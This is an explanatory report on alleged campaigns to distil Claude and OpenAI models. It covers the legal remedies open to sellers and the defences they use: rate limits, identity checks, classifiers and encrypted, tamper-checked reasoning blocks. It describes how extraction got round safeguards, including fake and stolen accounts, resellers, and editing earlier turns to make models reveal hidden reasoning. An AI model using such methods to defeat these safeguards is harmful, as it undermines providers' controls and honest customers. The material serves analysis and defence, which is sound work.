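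A log buyer does not need an account with the closed model's developer, so the developer has no account to ban. The purchase does not appear in the developer's traffic, and the original requests look normal because normal users sent them. A vendor can sell the same log to ten companies, but the model's developer would count each exchange at most once. Anthropic's figures could therefore greatly understate how many of Claude's answers end up in other companies' training sets.

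Logs are less useful than direct access in some ways. The buyer cannot choose the questions or have the teacher grade its student's attempts, and it gets only the text that the intermediary received, which usually leaves out the full reasoning trace. But a log of real programming sessions may show the teacher doing just the sort of long task that the buyer wants its student to learn, and the closed model's developer has no practical way to recall the log after it is sold.

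Anthropic could see some of SenseTime's activity because SenseTime also used Claude directly, to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. Anthropic does not say how it learned of the log purchases, but this direct use is a likely source. A developer that bought logs and never used Claude directly would be much harder to discover, and Anthropic could hardly name one in a report based on its own traffic.

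### MiniMax and the new Claude model

Anthropic detected MiniMax's first campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. During the campaign, Anthropic released a new Claude model, which it does not name. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Switching this quickly is technically easy. Each API request specifies a model by name, so a developer with thousands of prompts ready can send them to a different model by changing that name. MiniMax only needed to notice the release and decide that the new answers were worth having. Ordinary businesses also move to new models quickly, so the switch alone would not prove distillation.

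MiniMax began collecting answers from the new model within 24 hours of its release, though more than half of its traffic did not move to that model. This suggests that a seller who puts a better model on general sale has little time before rivals can start collecting from it. MiniMax still had to filter the answers and train on them, which takes far longer than a day, so it could have been many months before it had a model of similar ability.

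### How Anthropic decided who was responsible

Anthropic said in February that it had linked each campaign to a developer "with high confidence". It compared internet addresses and examined request metadata (information that accompanies a request's text) and the servers and other infrastructure involved. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people do the same things on their own platforms.

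Anthropic says it used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers there. The accounts also shared payment methods and sent similar requests with coordinated timing. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior employees. For MiniMax, Anthropic combined metadata with infrastructure evidence, then checked the timing of the traffic against the company's public product plans.

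These methods mainly identify who sent the requests. A Moonshot employee with a Claude account might be distilling or might prefer Claude for writing software, so Anthropic infers the purpose from the requests themselves. Its example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, which is harmless when one person sends it. When variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, training a model is a much better explanation than ordinary use.

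In its September report, Anthropic again claims high confidence but explains less about how it reached it. The explanation matters more than it did in February because the campaigns are larger and some shared accounts. To count 151 million exchanges for Alibaba, Anthropic had to separate them from the requests that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and perhaps others sent through the same network. It may have been able to do this reliably, since it says Alibaba's requests for reasoning traces all carried the same instruction, but it does not describe the procedure or give a margin of error.

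Anthropic's counts could be too low, because it can count only what it detected, or too high, if it attributed other customers' requests to a developer. SCSP, which supports stronger action against distillation, labels the February and June figures "provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts". Anthropic also had something to gain from large numbers. Its June letter asked Congress to penalise developers that distil and to tighten controls on chips, and Bloomberg notes that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public.

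The NSA, CISA and FBI support the general accusation, but their advisory cannot be used to check Anthropic's September counts. The agencies attribute billions of tokens to six developers, which is hard to reconcile with those counts, because Alibaba alone would have used 1.5 trillion tokens at even 10,000 per exchange. The agencies may have meant "billions" as a loose minimum or worked from older data, or the exchanges may have been far shorter than Lambert guessed.

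### How Beijing and the accused companies replied

The Chinese government has rejected the accusations each time. In April the White House circulated a memo accusing foreign groups based mainly in China of distilling American models, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reports that in July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its main model, and that China answered that its AI industry had progressed independently. Some outside researchers were also sceptical. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some pointed to the lack of evidence and others stressed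 the model's technical innovations.

The fullest reply came from China's Ministry of Commerce on 9 September, the day after the security agencies' advisory and the day before Anthropic's third disclosure. The ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said that some American companies had themselves disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* adds that the ministry objected to security agencies intervening in ordinary business. The Foreign Ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning,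 was more cautious, saying she had not read the reports but hoped the United States would avoid unfounded accusations, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026).

The ministry's complaint about evidence is fair, because neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published records that an outsider could check. Its comparison with American companies is weaker. China's leading developers publish many of their models' weights, often under licences that allow others to train on the outputs, so an American company can usually distil them without hiding who it is. The ministry defended distillation in general, but its statement, as Xinhua reports it, does not address false identities, stolen payment cards or customers' conversations that ended up with another company.

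The companies have said very little. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote about the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, for the state-owned Global Times. They instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Anthropic accused SenseTime too less than three months later. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request sent outside working hours. A company that may face American sanctions has good reason to say nothing, whether or not the accusation is true.

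## Do terms of service and the law prevent it?

The main American sellers all forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, and Anthropic also refuses to serve companies under Chinese control. If Anthropic's accusations are right, several developers broke both rules for months. Distillation itself "is not illegal", according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters investigation. A seller therefore has to rely on its contract or show that the distiller broke a law in the process.

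### What the contracts forbid

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement prohibits customers, with some exceptions, from using "Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) exempted, for example, models meant mainly to classify or organise data. The more recent *Business terms* also prohibit "model extraction or stealing attacks", and OpenAI's consumer terms forbid users to extract answers automatically.

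Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers, without the company's approval, to resell access to Claude or use it "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid customers to "develop models that compete with the Services". That ban was still in the terms in May 2026, according to *Gemini API Terms of Service*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

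These clauses leave room to argue about which models compete. Reuters found published papers in which Chinese researchers openly described using American models. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. Alibaba's models compete with OpenAI's, though a university experiment may not. The researchers put their names to these papers, so they apparently did not expect OpenAI to sue them.

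In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional ban to any company "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions", because Chinese companies were reaching Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives distillation as one of the reasons for the change. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that the rule also covers access through cloud services, and puts the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

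Every campaign for which Anthropic has published dates took place after this change, so the rule did not keep the developers out, but it did change their legal position. A Chinese developer could once open an account through a foreign subsidiary and break only the clause on competing models. Now it usually has to hide its identity, which gives Anthropic grounds for complaint beyond breach of contract.

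### Why a contract reaches so few of the people involved

A contract binds only the parties to it. When a transfer station opens an account under a false identity, Anthropic's contract is with whoever runs the station, and Anthropic may not be able to find that person. To hold the developer to the terms, Anthropic would have to show that the operator was acting on the developer's behalf. This might be possible where Anthropic has traced accounts to a developer's own researchers, as it says it did with DeepSeek. It would be much harder where the developer was one of a reseller's many customers.

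A developer that buys logs of other people's conversations with a model has not agreed to the provider's terms. Anthropic could pursue the customer who sold the logs, because its terms forbid customers to help anyone else do what the terms prohibit. But the terms prohibit accessing the service to build a competitor, and the buyer never accesses the service, so the seller could argue that they didn't help anyone do something prohibited. The seller could also point out that customers own the answers they receive under Anthropic's contract, as they do under OpenAI's.

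If Anthropic can prove that the developer signed, and the developer is outside Europe, the two sides have 45 days to settle the dispute informally before either can take it to a single arbitrator in San Francisco. The terms exclude damages for lost profits and limit other damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. By the earlier estimate, DeepSeek's first reported campaign, of 150,000 exchanges, would have cost at most about $94,000, so the damages could not be much higher. However, California law governs the contract and might not let a customer rely on that limit after deliberate fraud.

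OpenAI's agreement is tougher because its liability limit does not apply to wilful misconduct, and a customer who breaks the rule on competing models can owe lost profits.

The seller would then have to collect the award, probably through a Chinese court, because a Chinese developer keeps most of its staff and assets in China. China belongs to the New York Convention, a treaty under which courts generally recognise foreign arbitration awards, but a court can refuse if the parties never validly agreed to arbitrate. A developer that had used a reseller's account could argue that it never agreed.

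Damages would not undo the training either. Anthropic's terms leave it free to ask a court for an order, such as one forbidding the developer to publish the student model. That would do more to protect a restraint pledge than a payment would, but only if the order came before the release.

The contract's quickest remedy is suspension. Anthropic can cut off a customer without going to court if it reasonably believes the customer broke the rules, but it has to find the account first.

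### Copyright, trade secrets, computer misuse and fraud

Google has called extraction followed by distillation "effectively" a form of intellectual property theft, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. But intellectual property covers several separate rights, and a company that sued would have to say which one the distiller had violated.

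Copyright is probably the seller's weakest legal claim against distillation. American law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in Thaler v. Perlmutter in 2025, and a model's answers usually have none. A customer who contributed enough of the text might hold some rights, but the seller would not. OpenAI also assigns its rights in the output, "if any", to the customer. Anthropic does the same only for customers who comply with its terms, so it might keep its rights in a distiller's output, if it has any.

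Even with a valid copyright, the seller would have to argue against the defence it uses in other cases. In a 2023 submission to the US Copyright Office, quoted by Computer Weekly, Anthropic described training as an analysis of "statistical relationships between words and concepts" and said it was fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A Chinese developer could say the same about training on Claude's answers. Anthropic would have one good reply, which is that a student model competes directly with Claude, whereas Anthropic had argued that training on books does not stop anyone selling them.

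Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It works well against people who take internal documents. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, as Mahmood recounts. Ding had taken more than two thousand pages of confidential material about Google's AI technology. A distiller collects answers that an AI company sells to its customers, and Anthropic's terms class those answers as the customer's confidential information. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions, but concedes that whether outputs extracted in bulk count as trade secrets is a novel question.

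Companies have a better trade secret case over hidden reasoning traces, because they deliberately keep these from customers. OpenAI says it disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). American law allows people to discover a trade secret by reverse engineering but not by misrepresentation, so a court would have to decide whether sending a misleading prompt from a false account counts as one or the other. If a developer only asked the model to make up a plausible trace, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did, it is hard to say what secret the developer took.

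The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Breaking a provider's terms of service probably does not violate the Act by itself. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not violated it by searching a database for an improper purpose, because he was entitled to use that database. By the same reasoning, a customer with a genuine account who uses a model's answers to train a rival has misused them without exceeding authorised access.

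A developer that uses stolen API keys, or returns under a new name after a ban, has a much weaker defence. Just Security therefore argues that this Act may fit the campaigns better than trade-secret law. Anthropic's regional ban also weakens the defence, because a company barred from having an account cannot easily claim that it only misused one.

Fraud may be the most straightforward charge. If Anthropic's account of the resellers is right, prosecutors could use existing legal theories to charge them with using stolen payment cards. The charge is harder to prove if the distiller lied about its identity but paid in full. In Kousisis v. United States (2025), the Supreme Court held that using important lies to get someone to agree to a deal can be fraud even if the liar doesn't intend to cause them a financial loss. Prosecutors must still show that the liar sought money or property, and a court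 might not accept that access to a model is property.

Fraud charges also fit the resellers best. To convict a developer's managers, prosecutors would need evidence that the managers knew about the cards or the false names. A developer that only bought logs might not have committed fraud.

Just Security acknowledges that American prosecutors would struggle to bring defendants in China to trial, whatever the charge. It also quotes Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who asked Congress in May 2025 to make it a crime to intentionally distill a model against the seller's terms. His request suggests that existing law does not clearly criminalize it.

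No court seems to have tested any of these theories on a distillation campaign. In February, Fortune's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Anthropic had announced no lawsuit against the developers it accused. Neither Just Security's review of the legal options nor the Reuters investigation in November mentions a lawsuit or judgment over distillation. A company that sued would have to explain how it had identified the defendant, and other distillers could learn from that.

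### What governments had done by the end of 2026

The American government has mostly issued accusations and advice. The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI names six Chinese companies but does not bind or penalise anyone. The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers, and share what they find with one another. The White House's April memorandum, which made similar accusations, is not a law or a sanction either.

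Congress had two relevant bills before it. Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April. *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes a draft that would direct the government to identify entities in China and Russia that copy American models through improper queries. The government would then consider whether to impose sanctions. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill on 15 November, so the bill had apparently not become law by then.

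Two House members, one from each party, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October, and it went to the House science committee. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. It sets no deadline for the standards.

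Sanctions were still only a threat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and additions to the Entity List would be "on the table" when distillation amounted to intellectual property theft. Suppliers need a licence to provide controlled American goods and technology to the foreign organisations on that list, which the Commerce Department maintains. In November Hansen was still calling for the government to add the accused developers to the list, which suggests that it had not done so over distillation.

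Listing avoids most of the legal difficulties above. Commerce needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. Just Security proposes listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax first. If they continued, the government would cut them off from American cloud computing and sanction individual researchers and reseller operators. As a last step, it would impose full blocking sanctions on the companies.

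Zhipu's case suggests that putting a company on the Entity List would not by itself stop distillation. Commerce listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic says the company was distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. The listing limits what suppliers may send to Zhipu, but a reseller can still obtain answers under someone else's name and pass them on. According to Just Security, listed Chinese companies have also set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. A company with more foreign business to lose might respond differently.

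The US government can also restrict a model directly. In June 2026, it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from public use, then lifted the controls at the end of the month, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The roundup does not describe the controls as a response to distillation. Lawmakers from both parties questioned their legal basis, and a legal technology company sued. Withdrawing a new model this way would stop most distillation of it, but would also deny it to honest customers.

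Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Trump administration issued a binding rule on 16 November to restrict remote access to advanced American chips. According to VOA, the rule took effect three days later and covers certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some operators that already do so must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

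Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would affect some Chinese developers sooner, because they use other models' answers to refine intermediate releases. He expects limits on remote computing to have a major effect on the large pretraining runs behind their flagship models. One unnamed person familiar with Moonshot estimated that, in the extreme case of losing all access to overseas computing, its major releases could come more than a year apart, compared with roughly six months now. Nobody has published a comparable figure for losing access to Claude.

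### Beijing's warning and its private position

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the allegations in September and warned of "countermeasures" if the United States used them to "contain" Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). According to Just Security, China could do the most damage by restricting exports of critical minerals, because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. If the United States wants to punish distillers, it has to weigh the risk of retaliation against the benefit of punishing them, which nobody has measured.

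Chinese officials had been less combative in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told American officials they were open to acting where conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, an American official told Reuters. One person familiar with the discussions said Chinese developers had since asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. The accusations may therefore have made some developers more cautious, even without a penalty.

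Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, VOA reports. That addresses the claim that K3 depended on Claude, but Moonshot could have collected Claude's answers even if the improvement came from elsewhere.

### Is unauthorised distillation wrong?

Many people found Anthropic's complaint hard to take seriously because American developers had trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Lichtenberg puts this at around $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works. Music publishers were suing Anthropic for another $3 billion, and OpenAI faced 12 copyright cases in New York. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese developers' conduct differed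 from their own, and none replied before it published.

Just Security replies that the campaigns involved tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that authors can take an American developer to an American court. Authors do therefore have a better remedy than Anthropic does, but that does not make the original copying more acceptable. The point about fraud is stronger. The judge in the authors' case made a similar distinction in June 2025, when he ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. By the same reasoning, using false names and stolen cards would be wrong, but it would be much harder to object to a developer that trained on answers it had obtained honestly.

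American companies also train on output from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines did not need a false account to use it.

Elon Musk's admission that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models is more awkward for those who call distillation theft, because those models are closed and OpenAI's terms forbid the practice. The NSA, CISA and FBI treat xAI only as a victim. Just Security accepts that American developers may not be innocent, but bases its case for sanctions on the danger that copied abilities will reach China's military and intelligence services. That danger is a reason to treat Chinese developers differently from xAI, but it has little to do with who owns a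 model's answers.

Critics also see a commercial interest behind the warnings. Tom's Hardware points out that American developers have invested hundreds of billions of dollars, do not want a rival to give away a similar product, and have presented this as a matter of national security. That interest does not show that the companies' accounts of the campaigns are false. Anthropic also gave up revenue when it tightened its regional ban, which suggests that its concern about China is not only a pretext. However, a company may want to lose customers who copy its product.

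The companies also argue that distilled models lack the original's safeguards. There is still little evidence for this, and the danger does not depend on where the training data came from. A developer could train a dangerous model entirely on its own data and publish the weights without safeguards, and this would break no seller's terms. Another could distil Claude through stolen accounts and keep the resulting weights private, which would wrong Anthropic but would not make the capability public.

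## Do rate limits, identity checks and detection prevent it?

A seller that cannot rely on the courts can still limit how much each account uses, check who opens accounts, look for customers who are collecting training data, and withhold the reasoning traces that distillers most want. Through the summer of 2026, these measures did not stop the campaigns Anthropic reported. In October, the company published figures suggesting its newer defences work much better.

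### Why a limit on each account does little

A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens an account can use in a given time. It stops a distiller only if each of their accounts has to send far more than an honest customer would. Anthropic reports that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day across some 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds.

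A coding agent, a program that has a model work through a software task by itself, easily reaches this rate. It sends a new request each time the model reads a file, changes some code or runs a test. At one request every 30 seconds, it sends 960 in an eight-hour day.

The accounts in other campaigns were even quieter. The table uses Anthropic's counts, rounded.

| Campaign | Exchanges a day | Accounts | Exchanges a day per account | Average interval |
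|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 100 seconds |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 | 25,000 | 26 | 56 minutes |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | 1,500 | 13 | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| Moonshot's relay of customers' requests, ten days | 30,000 | 5,380 | Under 6 | 4 hours 18 minutes |

These averages are calculated as if every account stayed open throughout. Anthropic was banning accounts during the campaigns, so the remaining ones probably sent more than the average. Even at several times these rates, most accounts would look like ordinary customers.

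Lower limits would not help much. With a cap of 500 requests a day, Alibaba would have needed 6,000 accounts at its peak instead of 3,500, and one reseller network already ran more than 20,000. A cap of 100 would have required 30,000 accounts, but the coding agent described above would use up its daily allowance in 50 minutes. How well a limit works therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account.

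### Identity checks

In February Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It did not say why people chose these routes, but sellers often give such customers free or discounted use.

Stricter checks make false accounts slower and more expensive to open. If a check added $20 to the cost of each account, it would add $400,000 to the cost of replacing a network of 20,000 accounts, far less than the $38 million to $94 million estimated above for Alibaba's answers. But if the seller banned every account within a day, the check would add $36 million to the cost of keeping the network going for 90 days. Identity checks are therefore much more useful to a seller that also finds false accounts quickly.

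Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes a programme in which security professionals apply for tiers of access through a verification portal, because the company's classifiers may otherwise interrupt work such as malware analysis. Such checks are practical when a small group wants something unusual. Distillers mostly ask for ordinary programming help, so the seller would have to check nearly everyone. Toner told the senators that American companies' efforts against misuse had had "mixed success", and that the companies must weigh prevention against easy access to their products.

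An identity check also covers only the person who opens the account. A stolen API key may belong to a customer who has already passed the check, and a reseller with genuine company documents can pass it and then give anyone access. When customers reach the model through a cloud platform, the seller also depends on that platform's checks, as KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out.

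### Finding accounts that belong together

Sellers use detection to try to find customers who spread their requests across many accounts to stay under a per-account rate limit. Suppose 1,000 accounts each send 30 requests a day. The limit applies to each account separately, so they look like 1,000 light users. If they share a dozen payment cards, connect through the same few networks and send variations of one prompt at the same times, the seller can treat them as a single customer sending 30,000 requests a day.

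Each of these signals has innocent explanations. Students at one university may share an internet address, a large company may pay for a thousand accounts with one card, and people who copy a prompt from the same guide will send nearly identical requests. A seller therefore needs evidence from several signals before it bans anyone, and resellers' mixed traffic makes that evidence harder to get.

Sellers also use classifiers, models that estimate from requests or answers whether someone is trying to extract training data. By February Anthropic had built some to recognise requests for the step-by-step reasoning that distillers collect. Classifiers work best when the request is unusual. They are much less useful against a request to fix a faulty program, because a distiller and an honest programmer might send the same one. To catch distillers who send ordinary requests, the seller mostly has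 to rely on connections between accounts.

OpenAI says it has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week this year over unauthorised distillation, and that the pace rose significantly over the summer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. These figures are an ambiguous measure of success, because OpenAI is clearly catching many accounts but distillers keep opening new ones.

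Detection can also be slow. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, dates the first observed activity to the first week of July, so the campaign may have continued for nearly three months. The operators extracted hidden reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users, including the core group it linked to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

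### Hiding and summarising the reasoning

A seller can also make each exchange less useful to a distiller. Gemini once showed its full reasoning traces, but Google now hides them, as OpenAI does. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks Google probably hid them for fear of distillation. Customers commonly get a summary instead, which covers roughly what the model considered but leaves out many of the steps a student model would learn from.

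The model may need its earlier reasoning later in a long task, so the seller can't delete the reasoning trace. Anthropic's API returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block". The customer's software can't read the block, but stores it and sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue from it.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that distillers had been altering earlier parts of conversations to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The API now checks that each block of reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they don't match, the request fails, unless the customer has chosen to have the block removed instead.

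The check applies to every API account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the highest concentration of distillation there. On four of these six models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can reuse it. This makes stored conversations less useful to a distiller after a ban. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic also stops older models with weaker protections from reading the newer models' reasoning.

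OpenAI has adopted much the same design. *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol tie their hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and that the API discards the reasoning if someone changes an earlier message. OpenAI also trains the models to refuse requests for their reasoning and uses classifiers to check inputs and outputs.

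It is less clear how much a student loses without the full trace. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal experiment in which every run started from the same pretrained student. One student trained on what users normally see (final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's use of tools), while another also had the teacher's exact reasoning. The tasks covered programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. The student with exact reasoning usually did better after fine-tuning. After further reinforcement learning, it was ahead only when both students could use the most computing tested. With less, the student trained on summaries did better.

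OpenAI concludes that protecting a model's reasoning may limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. Its results suggest that this protection becomes less effective once a developer trains the student model further, which any serious developer would do. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that some defences look effective straight after distillation but fail after such training.

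### Anthropic's results of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The company measured this in reasoning tokens, and said in a statement carried by Reuters that the number distillers extract is now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before" (*New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, The Straits Times). The result therefore covers hidden reasoning, and there is no matching figure for the ordinary answers that distillers also collect.

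Anthropic credits a combination of measures, including restrictions on thinking blocks and a two-stage classifier that looks for direct or indirect attempts to obtain Claude's full reasoning. Internal and external teams tried to get past the classifier, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. The company describes the system as "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons", with a false positive rate below 0.1%. The classifier covers Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1, according to KultureGeek. Anthropic plans to add it to any future model powerful enough to attract distillers, but less advanced models may not have it.

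The company also says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation. In their coverage of the post, KultureGeek and the French technology site Clubic report that bans sometimes came less than two hours after a campaign began, while IBTimes UK says this happened "often". Even so, two hours at Alibaba's peak rate would yield about 250,000 exchanges, more than the whole DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic reported in February. A new campaign would presumably start more slowly.

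Anthropic caps the usage of customers who persist and charges them for some blocked requests, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The charges began on 24 September and apply even when Claude has produced no answer. They are meant to make repeated attempts expensive.

Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At $25 per million tokens, each trillion would bring in at most $25 million. If Lambert's guess about the length of an exchange is right, Alibaba's campaign alone would have used a few trillion. Giving up that revenue is good evidence that Anthropic wants to stop distillation, but weaker evidence that the new measures work.

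Anthropic made the measurements itself, and no independent auditor has checked them. This is a particular problem because Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If distillers found a method it did not recognise, its figure for extracted tokens would fall even though they were still getting the data. The results are also recent, with only six weeks between the first rules on preserved thinking and the October post. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet seen a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new system, and Clubic adds that the company does not know how long the protections will hold against new techniques.

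Even a very large percentage cut can leave a lot of data. If the reduction had applied to the number of exchanges in Alibaba's campaign, many could still have remained.

| Reduction | Exchanges left of 151 million | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15.1 million | Over 16 million in the three campaigns reported in February |
| 99% | 1.5 million | 800,000 samples used to fine-tune DeepSeek's small R1 models |

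This is only an illustration, because Anthropic measured reasoning tokens, and an exchange is not the same as a training example. But the earlier experiments showed that a developer can gain a lot from a small, well-chosen set of examples. A 90% cut would be a serious loss to a developer that needed every exchange, but would matter much less to one that had been collecting far more than it could use.

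### What honest customers pay

A false positive rate of 0.1% means the classifier wrongly blocks one honest request in a thousand. If it screened a hypothetical 100 million honest requests a day, it could block up to 100,000 of them. Some users would probably be blocked more often than others, since researchers who study how models reason, for example, may often send requests that resemble extraction.

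Long tasks make the problem worse. If a coding agent sends 500 requests and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance that at least one is blocked is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. In practice the errors would probably cluster in a few tasks, and most tasks would have none. Anthropic's rate is also an upper limit.

The share of blocked requests that come from honest customers depends on how common extraction is. The next table is for a hypothetical service that receives 100 million requests a day and uses a classifier that catches 95% of extraction attempts and wrongly blocks 0.1% of other requests.

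| Share of requests that are extraction attempts | Attempts blocked | Honest requests blocked | Honest share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 950,000 | 99,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95,000 | 99,900 | 51% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,500 | 99,990 | 91% |

If the defence drives distillers away, most of the people it still blocks will be honest. Since September, some of them have also had to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic charges only where it believes the filter's error rate is below 0.1%, but a customer whose normal work keeps triggering the filter could still be charged repeatedly.

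Some developers have also had to rewrite their software, because legitimate programs often edit earlier parts of a conversation, for instance to shorten it, insert a reminder or change the model's tools. Anthropic now offers other ways to do these things. Developers who have not adapted can let the API drop the affected thinking blocks, but Claude may then use significantly more output tokens, which the developer pays for. Customers also benefit, because leaving conversations unchanged lets the API reuse earlier processing more often, which makes answers faster and cheaper. The rule that one account cannot read another's thinking blocks also protects private information if a transcript leaks.

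### OpenAI, Google and the move between sellers

OpenAI published its own results on 20 November. It had automated attackers built on six models try to extract hidden reasoning, adapting their attempts to the system's responses.

| Reasoning the attackers tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

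At the old rate, an attacker trying to extract reasoning from an earlier request needed about two attempts for each success. At the new rate, it would need about 500. These rates come from a controlled test in which OpenAI knew about every attempt, so it could not miss a success as Anthropic might on live traffic. But the test included only the attacks that OpenAI's own attackers thought of, and real distillers have months to find others. OpenAI is also applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra.

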